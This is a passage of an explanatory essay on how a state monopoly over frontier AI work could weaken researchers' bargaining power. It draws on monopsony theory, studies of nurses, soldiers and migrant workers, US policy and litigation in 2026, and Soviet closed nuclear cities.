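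Caldwell and colleagues describe a simple model that links employers' shares of jobs to pay. In it, jobs at different labs are interchangeable and easy to find, and each lab chooses how many researchers to hire. Each lab then faces an elasticity equal to the market's elasticity divided by the lab's share of jobs. In the running example, the market's elasticity is 1, so a lab with a quarter of the jobs faces an elasticity of 4. Four such labs would together employ 800 researchers and pay them 8 each. If the state merged the labs, pay would fall to 5, a cut of almost 38 percent, and 300 researchers would leave frontier work.

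Measured effects of concentration are much smaller. Abel, Tenreyro and Thwaites (2020), in *The balance of power*, used a one percent sample of British employees from 1998 to 2017. They calculated the index for each of 85 industries in 39 regions and compared private-sector pay across these markets, controlling for age, occupation, firm productivity and other factors. Pay was between 1 and 2 percent lower in markets at the 75th percentile of concentration than in those at the 25th. A merger of four equal labs would quadruple the index, which, on their estimates for workers without a union agreement, is associated with about 2.4 percent lower pay.

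The British result and the model probably differ so much mainly because the index leaves out some jobs. A worker in a concentrated British industry can usually find a job in another industry or region. If frontier researchers had outside jobs nearly as good as their own, the market's elasticity might be 20 instead of 1, and the same merger would cut their pay by less than 4 percent. The British comparison also has weaknesses, since concentrated industries such as sewerage and postal services are unusual in other ways, and the index is a noisy estimate based on a sample. But the most important question for AI researchers is how good their jobs outside the frontier would be, and neither weakness helps answer it.

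A single employer's power over pay and conditions would vary among people at the same lab. An engineer who keeps a data center running could do similar work for any cloud company, but a specialist in training the largest models could not. The concentration index would still be 10,000, its maximum, for both under a state monopoly. To capture such differences, Abel and colleagues also measured each worker's outside option as average pay in other labor markets, weighted by how often people in the worker's own market moved there. Pay was about 0.3 percent higher where the outside option was 1 percent better. They also summarize an American study by Schubert, Stansbury and Taska, in which concentration could explain 21 percent of the pay gap between better- and worse-paying cities within an occupation, and the quality of jobs outside the occupation could explain another 13 percent.

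The index can also make a market look more competitive than it is. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, has many employers. Researchers posted image-tagging work there and offered people between 5 and 15 cents an image, chosen at random. Higher pay attracted few extra workers, with an elasticity of about 0.1.

Abel and colleagues found that concentration made almost no difference to pay for British workers covered by a collective agreement, a contract on pay and conditions between employers and a union. But the agreements did nothing to offset concentration for high-skilled workers, so they may not protect AI researchers.

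### Nurses, soldiers and migrant workers

Until 1991 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) paid nurses in its hospitals on a national scale with only minor local adjustments. In 1990 a new nurse in Milwaukee earned $11.65 an hour at the VA and an average of $11.20 at other hospitals. In San Francisco the VA paid $14.00 and other hospitals paid $16.30. A law that took effect in April 1991 tied each VA hospital's pay to the local rate. Most had been paying less and had to give raises.

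Staiger, Spetz and Phibbs (2010), in *Is There Monopsony in the Labor Market?*, treated the law as a natural experiment because the hospitals had not chosen the raises. They followed 155 VA hospitals, and 1,179 other hospitals within 60 miles of one, from 1990 to 1992. Their estimates of the elasticity averaged about 0.1, so a hospital that raised starting pay by 10 percent relative to its nearest competitors would gain only about 1 percent more nursing staff.

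Under the formula, an elasticity of 0.1 means nurses earn 9 percent of the value they add, which is hard to believe. The estimate has a wide margin of error, and a simple comparison of VA and other hospitals gives an elasticity of about 1, with an even wider margin. Two years is also a short time for nurses to change jobs. The study used starting pay, which rose more at the VA than experienced nurses' pay did, so it may understate how strongly nurses responded. The safest conclusion is that even hospitals in cities with many competitors had considerable power over pay, at least for a year or two.

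When the nearest VA hospital raised pay by 10 percent, other hospitals within 15 miles raised theirs by about 1.8 percent, those 15 to 30 miles away by 1.0 percent, and those farther away by 0.5 percent. The reverse might happen if the state took over the frontier labs and cut pay. Technology companies and banks would no longer have to compete with the labs' old salaries for the same people, so researchers' outside options might get worse too.

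Armed forces are a closer match for a state AI program, since a country's government is usually the only lawful employer of soldiers and has to draw recruits away from civilian careers. Asch and Heaton (2008), in *Monopsony and Labor Supply in the Army and Navy*, estimated that the elasticity of labor supply between 1998 and 2007 was 2.4 for the US Army and 0.4 for the Navy. By the formula, soldiers would earn about 71 percent of the value they add and sailors 29 percent, but neither service sells its output, so nobody can compare those figures with revenue. The estimates suggest that the power of being the only employer of a kind varies widely from case to case. The Army's elasticity was higher after the invasion of Iraq and in states where fewer people supported compulsory service, perhaps because pay matters more to recruits who do not particularly want to serve.

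Neither the nurses nor the soldiers lost their outside options, however. A reform in the United Arab Emirates is a closer comparison, although it expanded workers' outside options instead of removing them. Before 2011, a migrant worker there generally needed his employer's written permission to take another job, even after his contract had ended. Without it, he had to leave the country. The reform let workers change employers without permission once their contracts had expired.

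A 2016 study by Suresh Naidu, Yaw Nyarko and Shing-Yi Wang compared migrants whose contracts expired before the reform with those whose contracts expired after it. The freedom to change employers raised earnings by roughly 10 percent. More workers changed employers, but firms still kept more of their staff because fewer workers went home. Most of the benefit therefore went to people who stayed with their employer. Kline cites the study among those suggesting that restrictions on migrants' job mobility can widen markdowns. The migrants were mostly low-paid and had many potential employers once the law let them move, so the 10 percent figure is a poor guide to what AI researchers would lose. But unlike the British comparison, it comes from an actual change in whether people could leave for a competitor.

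### Conditions and control at work

An employer with monopsony power can make a job worse without cutting the salary. For example, a state could pay researchers generously but forbid them to publish. In the theory that Caldwell and colleagues review, a monopsonist marks down the value of the whole job, including its conditions, and the markdown on pay alone may be larger or smaller than that overall markdown.

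When all employees share the same conditions, the employer gains most by pleasing those closest to leaving. Suppose most researchers at a state laboratory want to publish, but the few who might quit want better schools for their children. The laboratory would gain more by building a school than by lifting its ban on publishing. Caldwell and colleagues describe Sharma's study of Brazilian textile firms, in which women were less likely than men to leave over pay, and the firms offered too little of the conditions that women valued.

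Arindrajit Dube, Suresh Naidu and Adam Reich studied dignity at work among Walmart employees. According to Naidu and Dube's summary of the results, about 8 percent of workers said they would quit for a hypothetical job paying around $11 an hour, and about 24 percent for one paying around $15. Workers cared about fair treatment and predictable schedules, and wanted these more when their pay was higher. In theory, this means an employer that holds down pay will also provide less dignity than it would in a competitive market.

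The study also tested whether higher pay leads to worse conditions. Walmart's own $11 minimum wage raised pay more in some places than in others, and conditions did not get worse where pay rose most. If AI researchers are similar, high salaries would make them more likely to care about how managers treat them. But hourly shop staff are very different from AI researchers, and most of the evidence comes from answers to questions about hypothetical jobs.

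Being unable to go elsewhere also changes how an employer gets people to work hard. Caldwell and colleagues set out a model in which a worker can coast and risk dismissal. If she works properly, she gets her pay, w, minus the cost of the effort, c. If she coasts, she keeps her full pay unless the employer catches her, which happens with probability P, and then she has to fall back on her outside option, b. She works properly only if

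w ≥ b + c/P.

Suppose the effort costs her 0.5 and the employer would catch her shirking a quarter of the time. With a rival's offer of 7, she would need at least 9 to make the effort worthwhile. If her only alternative were the outside job worth 2, she would need only 4, because dismissal would leave her with much less. The employer could reduce that to 3 by watching her closely enough to double its chance of catching her. A single employer can therefore get the same effort for less money, and it can save more by replacing some of the pay with supervision.

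Research is hard to supervise, however. A manager can tell whether a researcher is at her desk but not easily whether she is thinking about the problem, so P is probably low and the employer would still need to pay her well above her outside option. Cutting pay can also hurt productivity and retention. Emanuel and Harrington found that when a large warehouse company raised its starting wage, productivity went up and fewer people left.

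### Would a state use this power?

The pay formula assumes an employer that maximizes profit, but a state might value AI research for its military uses or for national prestige. Suppose it valued each researcher's work at 16, when the private labs had valued it at 10. With an elasticity of 1, the formula would give pay of 8, the same as the four competing labs paid. The researchers would get only half of what the state thought their work was worth, but they might not notice or mind.

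A government may also base pay on a hiring target or a fixed budget rather than on what each person adds. If it wanted 800 researchers in the running example, it would have to pay 8 whether or not it had rivals. If the legislature gave it 2,500 for salaries, it could hire 500 people at 5. Pay under state ownership would therefore be very different in a country racing a rival power than in one trying to cut public spending. In both cases the government would decide how much to spend, because no competitor would force it to raise pay.

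Pay rules are another reason governments do not behave like textbook monopsonists. A profit-seeking employer with the VA's market power would have adjusted pay city by city. The VA instead overpaid slightly in Milwaukee, underpaid badly in San Francisco and had trouble filling its vacancies. VA hospitals could ask the central office for permission to pay more, but Staiger and colleagues report that budgets limited these exceptions and that approval often came after local pay had risen again.

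Such rules could hurt AI researchers much more than a deliberate markdown would. The General Schedule, the main pay scale for US federal civil servants, is capped a little below $200,000, well below even the base salaries of Anthropic's staff engineers. A government that nationalized the labs would have to exempt researchers from the scale, perhaps by employing them through a contractor, or lose many of those who could afford to leave. Lawmakers might well approve exceptions for a few famous scientists but balk at paying several thousand researchers more than the president.

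Paying scarce staff extra is harder when their colleagues find out. Dube, Giuliano and Leonard found that workers' decisions to quit a large American retailer depended strongly on how their pay compared with that of close coworkers, but only weakly on how it compared with the market. If AI researchers feel the same way, a state would have to choose between raising everyone's pay and upsetting most of its staff. If it could pay people differently, Robinson's theory suggests it would give the largest markdowns to those least able to leave. Scientists with private fortunes or serious offers from abroad might do very well, while less well-known specialists might fare badly.

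Habit or a sense of fairness may keep an employer from using all its power, but that restraint may not last. When companies appointed managers with business degrees, Acemoglu and colleagues found that wages fell, more workers quit and profits rose, while productivity stayed the same. Caldwell and colleagues take this as a sign that the earlier managers could have paid less but held back. A minister who treats researchers generously in the first year of a state program cannot promise that the next minister will do the same.

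### Trained researchers and new recruits

People who already work at the frontier have spent years learning skills that may be worth much less anywhere else. Students have not yet done so and can still become doctors or traders. They would respond to a pay cut more strongly than trained researchers, but the effect on the employer would come later.

Estimates of ε are higher when people have longer to respond. Bassier and Manning, as reported by Caldwell and colleagues, found an elasticity of between 1 and 2 in the short run and between 4 and 6 in the long run. By the formula, an employer that considered only the short run might pay 60 percent of what the last worker adds, while one that considered the long run would pay over 80 percent. A government facing an election might cut researchers' pay and lose few of them that year, even if good students stopped applying and the next government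 had to deal with the shortage.

The state could also treat new recruits and existing staff differently. The Emirates reform raised the earnings of migrants already in the country but reduced firms' demand for new migrants and lowered the newcomers' earnings. Before the reform, a firm could expect to keep a new migrant at low pay for years, so it was worth paying more to recruit him. A state AI program might likewise offer recruits large signing bonuses and then give them small raises once they had specialized. Recruits who expected this would want more money at the start or a contract that protected their later pay.

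A state that needed a steady supply of young researchers would have to maintain the job's good reputation, since recruits would ask current staff what it was like. That would give some protection to older staff who could no longer leave. The protection would be weaker if the state expected AI systems to do most of the research within a few years, because it would then need few new recruits.

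## How a state could become the only frontier AI employer

Governments rarely take over an industry in one step, and most forms of state control would leave AI researchers with more than one possible employer. *Nationalization* means the state takes ownership or direct command of frontier AI development. *Soft nationalization* means the state controls privately owned AI companies through contracts, licenses, equity stakes, security rules or emergency powers. Kalash counts many of these softer measures as nationalization and concludes that nationalization has already begun.

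The number of labs that could hire a researcher matters more to her than who owns them. The table lists the main routes to a single state employer, from mildest to most drastic, and the US position in early December 2026.

| Route | Frontier employers left | Could a researcher who quits still do frontier work? | US position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and equity stakes | All the current labs | Yes, at another lab | The government buys AI and owns shares in dozens of companies; stakes in frontier labs are only talk |
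| Licenses for models or training runs | As many as get licenses | Yes, at another licensed lab, but she could not freely start her own | Officially voluntary testing before release; compulsory licensing is only a bill |
| Control of computing power | As many as get enough chips | Only at a lab the state supplies | Export controls, but no rationing among US labs |
| Merger into one project | One, perhaps with several contractors | Only in the same program or abroad | Only talk |
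| Seizure of every lab | One | Only abroad | Only talk |

This ranking reflects how each route affects the companies, and researchers might rank the routes differently. If the state seized a single lab, the owners would lose control of it, but the staff could leave for other labs. If the state instead licensed only one lab, that lab's shareholders would keep their property, but frontier researchers would have no other lab to work for.

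### Contracts and equity stakes

A government that buys AI from a lab is one customer among many and has no say in whom rival labs hire. Owning shares can give it more influence. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reports a count by the Cato Institute, a think tank. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals, some for warrants that the government could later exchange for shares. The best-known holding is about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. The government also has a "golden share" in US Steel that lets it veto some corporate decisions.

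No such deal with a frontier lab has gone beyond talk. When asked whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Altman reportedly discussed offering the government 5 percent of OpenAI and suggested that other leading AI companies put similar stakes into a public fund (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go further, imposing a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on the biggest AI companies and putting the shares into a sovereign wealth fund (PYMNTS, *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public*, 2026).

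A public fund that owned half of every lab could affect researchers substantially, even if the labs stayed separate companies, whereas a 5 percent stake without votes would hardly affect them. When two labs bid for the same researcher, the fund would bear half the cost of her raise whichever lab she chose. If it could vote its shares, it would have a financial reason to discourage the labs from poaching each other's staff. Kalash proposes, for other reasons, capping or suspending the voting rights of any public stake, which would also remove most of this danger.

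### Licenses

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked AI companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. He also told the Treasury and two security agencies to set up classified tests of models' cyberattack capabilities and decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. In the order, he expressly disclaimed any authority to require licenses for developing or distributing models, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

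Officials finished the testing framework by the beginning of August but did not publish it. Neither they nor the companies have to release the results or say which companies took part (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

Some analysts think the scheme is compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) notes that within weeks of the order, the administration had revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest model, over security fears. According to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that, under government pressure,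 it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organizations vetted by federal officials. A company that relies on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test.

But these measures restricted only the use of finished models, so a researcher whose lab had to delay a release could still take a job at another lab. Requiring a license for training runs would affect her more directly, because the state would decide how many frontier employers there were. Under such a system, the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic would have needed the government's permission as well as investors and computers.

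Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would require government authorization to develop certain advanced models. It would also permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily halt some other development. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the bill remains in committee and that some violators could face up to 20 years in prison. A halt would weaken researchers' bargaining power even if the state never hired them, because many of their alternatives at other labs would disappear. Compulsory licensing would probably require legislation like this bill, because no agency clearly has the power to impose it.

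### Computing power

A frontier lab needs so many specialized chips that a state could choose the frontier employers by deciding who gets them. The United States rationed metals in a similar way during the Second World War. From 1943 the War Production Board allotted steel, copper and aluminum among war programs, and a factory without an allotment could keep its staff but had little for them to make. If the state rationed AI chips, a lab that got none could still hire researchers, but they would gain little by going there.

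Governments can also trade computing power for influence. India's government pays for some of the computing that domestic AI companies use. It might take a small stake in one of them, Sarvam AI, according to reports that Kalash cites. The US government has used export controls to limit chip sales abroad, and in January 2026 it made some sales to China conditional on receiving a share of the proceeds. It has not so far rationed chips among American labs.

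Trump said in November that he had considered taking a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, but no talks had been reported at that point. Nvidia's board dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and reinstated him less than two weeks later, allegedly after intense lobbying by the White House, according to Mint. This suggests that a president might not need to own the company to get his way, although influencing who runs Nvidia is far from deciding which labs it supplies.

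### A merger or a seizure

A government could persuade the labs to combine, perhaps by waiving competition law and promising a large contract, or it could seize them. Either route would leave one employer, but a seizure would be much harder to carry out legally. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could not do so without authority from Congress. Even with that authority, the US government would have to pay the labs' owners fair compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

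Compensation for a state takeover could strengthen some researchers' bargaining position. Those with vested shares would receive cash, and some could then afford to quit immediately. Those with mostly unvested options would depend on how the government treated those options. A state that wanted to keep both groups would have reason to pay in installments that stopped when people left.

Seizure can also restrict employees' collective action. The US government seized the country's soft-coal mines in May 1946, and the miners walked out that November. The Supreme Court upheld heavy fines against their union the following year, partly because a law that limited court orders against strikers did not protect workers whose employer was the government.

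### The atomic energy monopoly

The closest American precedent for a state monopoly over a new technology is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction) and of nearly all the plants that produced it. Private citizens and companies could not own the material or make atomic weapons.

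The Commission employed few of the scientists directly. It paid the University of California to run Los Alamos, where the first bombs had been designed, the University of Chicago to run Argonne National Laboratory, and General Electric to run the plutonium works at Hanford. A weapons physicist could therefore work for a university, although only the government could fund her research or use the result.

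Congress could create a government monopoly on atomic energy more easily in 1946 than it could create one on frontier AI. The government had built the bomb factories with public money, so there was hardly any private industry to take over. Fissile material also had few other uses at the time, whereas AI chips run online shops and weather forecasts as well as frontier models. Banning private ownership of these chips would be absurd, so a state would have to regulate how many one company could use together, or for what purpose.

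The monopoly also left physicists a better alternative than AI researchers might have. They could leave weapons work for a university and still do physics, as many did after the war. Universities today cannot afford to train a frontier model, but an AI researcher who moved to one could teach or study smaller models. Some people would enjoy that, and others would regard it as the end of their career.

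Congress later ended the civilian part of the monopoly. In 1954 it let private companies build and operate nuclear reactors under license, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel. Nuclear engineers could then work for private employers, but the government was still the only customer for weapons designers' work.

### Can contractors compete?

A state project that kept OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as separate contractors would look like a market with three employers. How much they actually competed for a researcher would depend on what the researcher was asking for.

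Suppose the researcher from the earlier examples earns 7.5 at one contractor and dislikes a surveillance program as much as a pay cut of 2, so staying is worth 5.5 to her. Another contractor offers her 7. If it were an independent lab that did no surveillance work, moving would be worth 7 and her threat to leave would be credible. If it supplied its models to the same program, moving would be worth only 5 and she would stay. The offer would still limit how far her contractor could cut her pay, because at a salary of 6, staying would be worth only 4 and she would leave.

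Separate contractors can therefore preserve some of a researcher's power over pay and conditions while removing most of her power over how her work is used. She could escape a bad manager or an unpleasant city by changing contractors. She might also be able to leave a project she found distasteful if another contractor worked on something else, but the first contractor would continue the project without her. When the Atomic Energy Commission opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in 1952, it chose the University of California, which already ran Los Alamos, to run it.

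The government could also limit competition over pay by limiting what its contractors spent. On contracts that reimburse a company's costs, federal law already caps how much of any employee's annual pay the government will cover. The cap was $646,000 in 2024, less than half of the average stock award at OpenAI the following year. Agencies can make exceptions for scientists and engineers they badly need. A contractor can also add its own money, though one with no private customers would probably have little to add.

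### Stopping workers from changing jobs

A state can also leave several employers in business but restrict workers' movement between them. The United States and Britain did this during the Second World War, when munitions factories, shipyards and mines competed for the same workers.

The US War Manpower Commission, set up in 1942, generally required a worker in an essential job to get a "statement of availability" from his current employer or the government's employment service before another employer could hire him. Without one, he usually had to stay out of essential work for 60 days. He could still quit, but two months without wages would have discouraged most people. Migrants in the United Arab Emirates faced a harsher version of this rule until 2011.

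Britain went further with the Essential Work Order of 1941, which made it an offense for a worker in a listed workplace to leave without an official's permission. The employer also needed permission to dismiss him, except for serious misconduct, and had to guarantee a minimum weekly wage. British workers got some security in return for losing their outside options. AI researchers whose government barred them from leaving their jobs might ask for similar protections, though a guaranteed wage would do little for someone who objected to the project.

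The draft gave American men another reason to stay in their jobs. Local draft boards could defer a man whose civilian job was important to the war, but if he quit, he might lose the deferment and end up in the army. The army also assigned some drafted scientists and technicians to Los Alamos, where they worked in uniform for soldiers' pay.

In the running example, a researcher whose best job outside the frontier is worth 2 might value being drafted at minus 5. If quitting gave her an even chance of either outcome, her outside option would fall to minus 1.5. A state could therefore weaken her bargaining position without changing her contract or closing any labs. For a foreign researcher, losing a visa could have much the same effect.

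Even in wartime, the United States never imposed a general draft of civilians into particular jobs. Roosevelt asked Congress for a national service law in January 1944, but Congress did not pass one. The labor controls that did exist depended on a war that most workers supported, and they ended soon after it. An AI race without open fighting would probably justify such controls less well.

### What US law allows in peacetime

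The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the law most often mentioned as a way to compel AI companies. It lets the president require companies to fill government orders before anyone else's and allocate materials and facilities for national defense. But the power to prioritize orders does not cover employment contracts. The government might be able to order a lab to deliver a model, but it could not use that power to order a particular researcher to train it, and the lab would have to replace any researcher who resigned.

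The Thirteenth Amendment bars slavery and involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In 1944 the Supreme Court used it to strike down a Florida law that let employers threaten workers with prison for quitting after taking an advance on their wages. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a worker's defense against "oppressive hours, pay, working conditions, or treatment" is "the right to change employers".

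A state monopoly could make that defense nearly useless to AI researchers without violating the amendment. A researcher would keep her right to quit, but the Constitution does not guarantee that anyone else will be able to hire her for the same work. In the running example, the law protects her access to the job worth 2, but not to the job worth 7. Courts have also long held that the military draft is not involuntary servitude. The government has not drafted anyone since 1973, and could not resume the draft unless Congress passed a new law.

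### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The United States came closest to compelling a frontier lab in February 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating over a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic wanted to keep its restrictions against using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose and would not let a private supplier decide how the armed forces used their tools, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

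Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, did not carry out the threat to use the Defense Production Act. Instead, on February 27, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for foreign adversaries. Military contractors were supposed to cut ties with Anthropic, so the company stood to lose far more than one contract. The government based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

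In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude" (The Week, *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*). On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims and found that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it. She also thought the government was inconsistent when it proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology and then, days later, called the company a danger to national security (MeriTalk, *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*).

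The government won the other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would use the restrictions it trains into Claude to block tasks the contract allowed. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but wrote that the test depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They also found no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) calls that inconsistent with the California findings.

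On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using it.

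Anthropic could hold out because it had other customers. Employees who agreed with the two restrictions did not have to threaten to resign, since their employer was already refusing to drop them. In a state laboratory, they would have had to argue for the restrictions themselves, to the department that wanted them gone. The Pentagon could also buy AI from other companies, which probably made compelling Anthropic less urgent than if it had been the only supplier.

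The appeals court's decision makes it more expensive for a lab to give in to its employees' objections. In the running example, dropping the surveillance contract cost the lab 2.2, while keeping it would have meant 3 in raises to retain two objectors, so the lab dropped it. If the government also discouraged other customers from using the lab, dropping the contract might cost 3.5. The lab would then pay the raises and keep the contract, even though both researchers' rival offers were as good as before.

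### Arguments for and against a state project

The US government has little capacity of its own to develop frontier AI. The Commerce Department's center for testing AI models has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026). That budget would cover about eight employees at Anthropic's reported spending on pay per employee.

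Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what role the government should play. They will also recommend ways to respond to AI incidents under existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Force will not be a research laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains, so it will not give frontier researchers an alternative to their current employers. Its report could recommend a larger role for the state, though Trump has repeatedly said he does not want to hold the industry back.

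People who want a state project usually cite security or accountability. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the government would end up running AI development, largely because he thought private labs could not protect their models from foreign spies. Ackerman is more concerned with accountability. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction. Because other people's jobs, freedom and perhaps lives depend on it, he does not want a few very rich men to control it, since they do not have to face voters as elected officials do.

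Some researchers might welcome more government involvement. CBS News reported that in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing frontier AI. The statement did not ask for nationalization, but researchers who trusted a state program to be more careful than a company racing its competitors might accept worse pay there and would have fewer objections.

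Opponents worry about what a government would do with so much power. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for sweeping political control, for much the same reasons each time. Kalash, who favors limited public stakes, warns that a badly designed takeover could turn AI into a surveillance tool. He also doubts that a government can be a company's owner, customer and regulator at once without special safeguards. A researcher who objected to how the state used a model would have to complain to the state, which would also be her employer.

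Public accountability also depends on the public knowing what the government is doing. In 2026, the administration kept its testing framework confidential, and its testing center stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. A project that developed models for intelligence agencies would probably be even more secretive. Ackerman's argument is stronger if elected legislators could inspect the project and researchers could speak to them freely.

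The other common objection is that the staff would leave. A government can take over a company's computers and model files, but not the researchers' knowledge of how to train the next model. Many core researchers are rich enough to stop working, and foreign labs would want them. Some would stay out of patriotism or curiosity, or because they couldn't do frontier work anywhere else. If enough of the others threatened to leave before the takeover was complete, the state would have to offer them something to stay, and it would have a strong reason to make leaving harder.

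Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and want stricter rules for AI companies, though the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) predicts that these will be hard to achieve. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that Democrats would also look into the government's shareholdings. A Congress that investigates the government's 10 percent stake in Intel seems unlikely to approve a quick seizure of the AI labs, unless a serious attack or accident changes its mind.

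## Closed research cities and limits on travel

A rival lab's offer is worth less to a researcher if accepting it means giving up her house, interrupting her partner's career and asking an official for permission to leave town. A state can therefore weaken her bargaining position without closing any rival lab, by moving her work to a place that is hard to leave. The extreme case is a *closed research city*, a settlement built around secret work where people need official permission to enter, live there or leave. Travel controls can have some of the same effects on researchers in ordinary cities.

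### What it costs to leave

In the running example under alternating offers, the rival's offer of 7 raised the researcher's pay from 5 to 7. Suppose her lab is in a remote city and leaving would cost her family 3 a year. Her partner would earn 1.5 less, housing would cost 1 more than the lab's subsidized flat, and replacing the lab's free school would cost 0.5. After these costs, the rival's job is worth 4 to her, less than the 5 she can get without it, so her lab no longer has to match the offer. Her pay falls to 5, as it would if the rival had closed.

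Her threat to resign over the surveillance contract stops working at an even lower moving cost. At the fixed salary of 7.5, staying is worth 5.5 to her while the contract continues, so a moving cost of 1.5 is enough to make the rival's job no better than staying.

A one-time cost would have to be much larger than a yearly one to keep her from leaving. If she expected to spend three years at the rival lab, a one-time loss would have to be about 9, or $900,000, to match a cost of 3 a year. Frontier labs can easily pay for movers, and a rival that badly wanted her might cover much more. It would find it harder to replace her partner's career, and it could not buy her an exit permit.

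Requiring a permit to leave can discourage researchers from applying for one, even when officials often grant it. Suppose a researcher's current job is worth 5 to her, a job elsewhere is worth 7, and she has an even chance of getting a permit. If officials refuse, her managers will no longer trust her, and her current job will be worth only 3. Applying is therefore worth 5 on average, the same as not applying, so she has no reason to apply even if moving costs nothing.

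There is some evidence that benefits tied to a job discourage people from leaving it. In *Employment-Based Health Insurance and Job Mobility* (1994), Brigitte Madrian compared American workers who would have lost valuable insurance by quitting with workers who had less to lose. She estimated that the fear of losing insurance reduced voluntary job changes by about 25 percent, though some later studies found a much smaller effect. In a closed city, a worker could lose her home, her children's school and her doctor along with her job.

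Partners' careers matter too. Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn, in *Power Couples* (2000), found that the share of American couples with two college degrees who lived in large metropolitan areas rose from 32 percent in 1940 to 50 percent in 1990. They thought this was mainly because two professionals struggle to find good jobs in a small place. Janice Compton and Robert Pollak later argued that educated people were mostly meeting each other in big cities, not moving there as couples. In a city with one large employer, a researcher's partner probably works for it as well, so a resignation could cost the family both incomes.

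A remote researcher may also hear of fewer jobs. The Danish workers in Caldwell and Harmon's study learned about openings from former colleagues, but in a closed city most people a researcher has worked with still work for her employer. If she applies elsewhere, she may be unable to say what she has done for the past ten years. A rival that cannot tell her from an average researcher will probably make her an average offer, which would underpay the best researchers the most.

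### The Soviet nuclear cities

The Soviet Union began building closed cities for its nuclear weapons program in 1946. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* lists ten, the last dating from 1957. The weapons designers worked at Sarov, about 400 kilometers from Moscow, and later also at Snezhinsk in the Urals. The other cities enriched uranium, made plutonium or assembled warheads. None of the ten appeared on maps. In ordinary documents, officials used the name of a nearby town and a number, so Sarov became Arzamas-16.

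Sarov occupied 232 square kilometers inside a double fence. The laboratories and factories had their own fences and armed guards. Visitors to another controlled zone outside the city could not stay overnight or pick mushrooms.

New staff needed a recommendation from someone already in the program and had to pass a background investigation. On arrival they signed a promise not to reveal anything that could help locate the city, including the names of nearby rivers. They could not make personal phone calls to people outside the city, censors read their letters, and officials encouraged them to see less of people who lived elsewhere. These restrictions would have made it very hard for staff to look for other jobs and for recruiters to find them.

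At first, residents could leave only on business and, rarely, for medical treatment or a family emergency. The security director had to approve each trip, and his officers checked its length. Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia*, a popular account, adds that the authorities took away specialists' passports and travelers left with a cover story. Residents' identity papers listed the nearest regional center as their home. Nadezhda Kutepova grew up in the plutonium city of Ozersk, but her birth certificate lists Chelyabinsk. When she visited her grandmother in the 1970s and 1980s, her parents told her to get away from anyone who asked where she was from.

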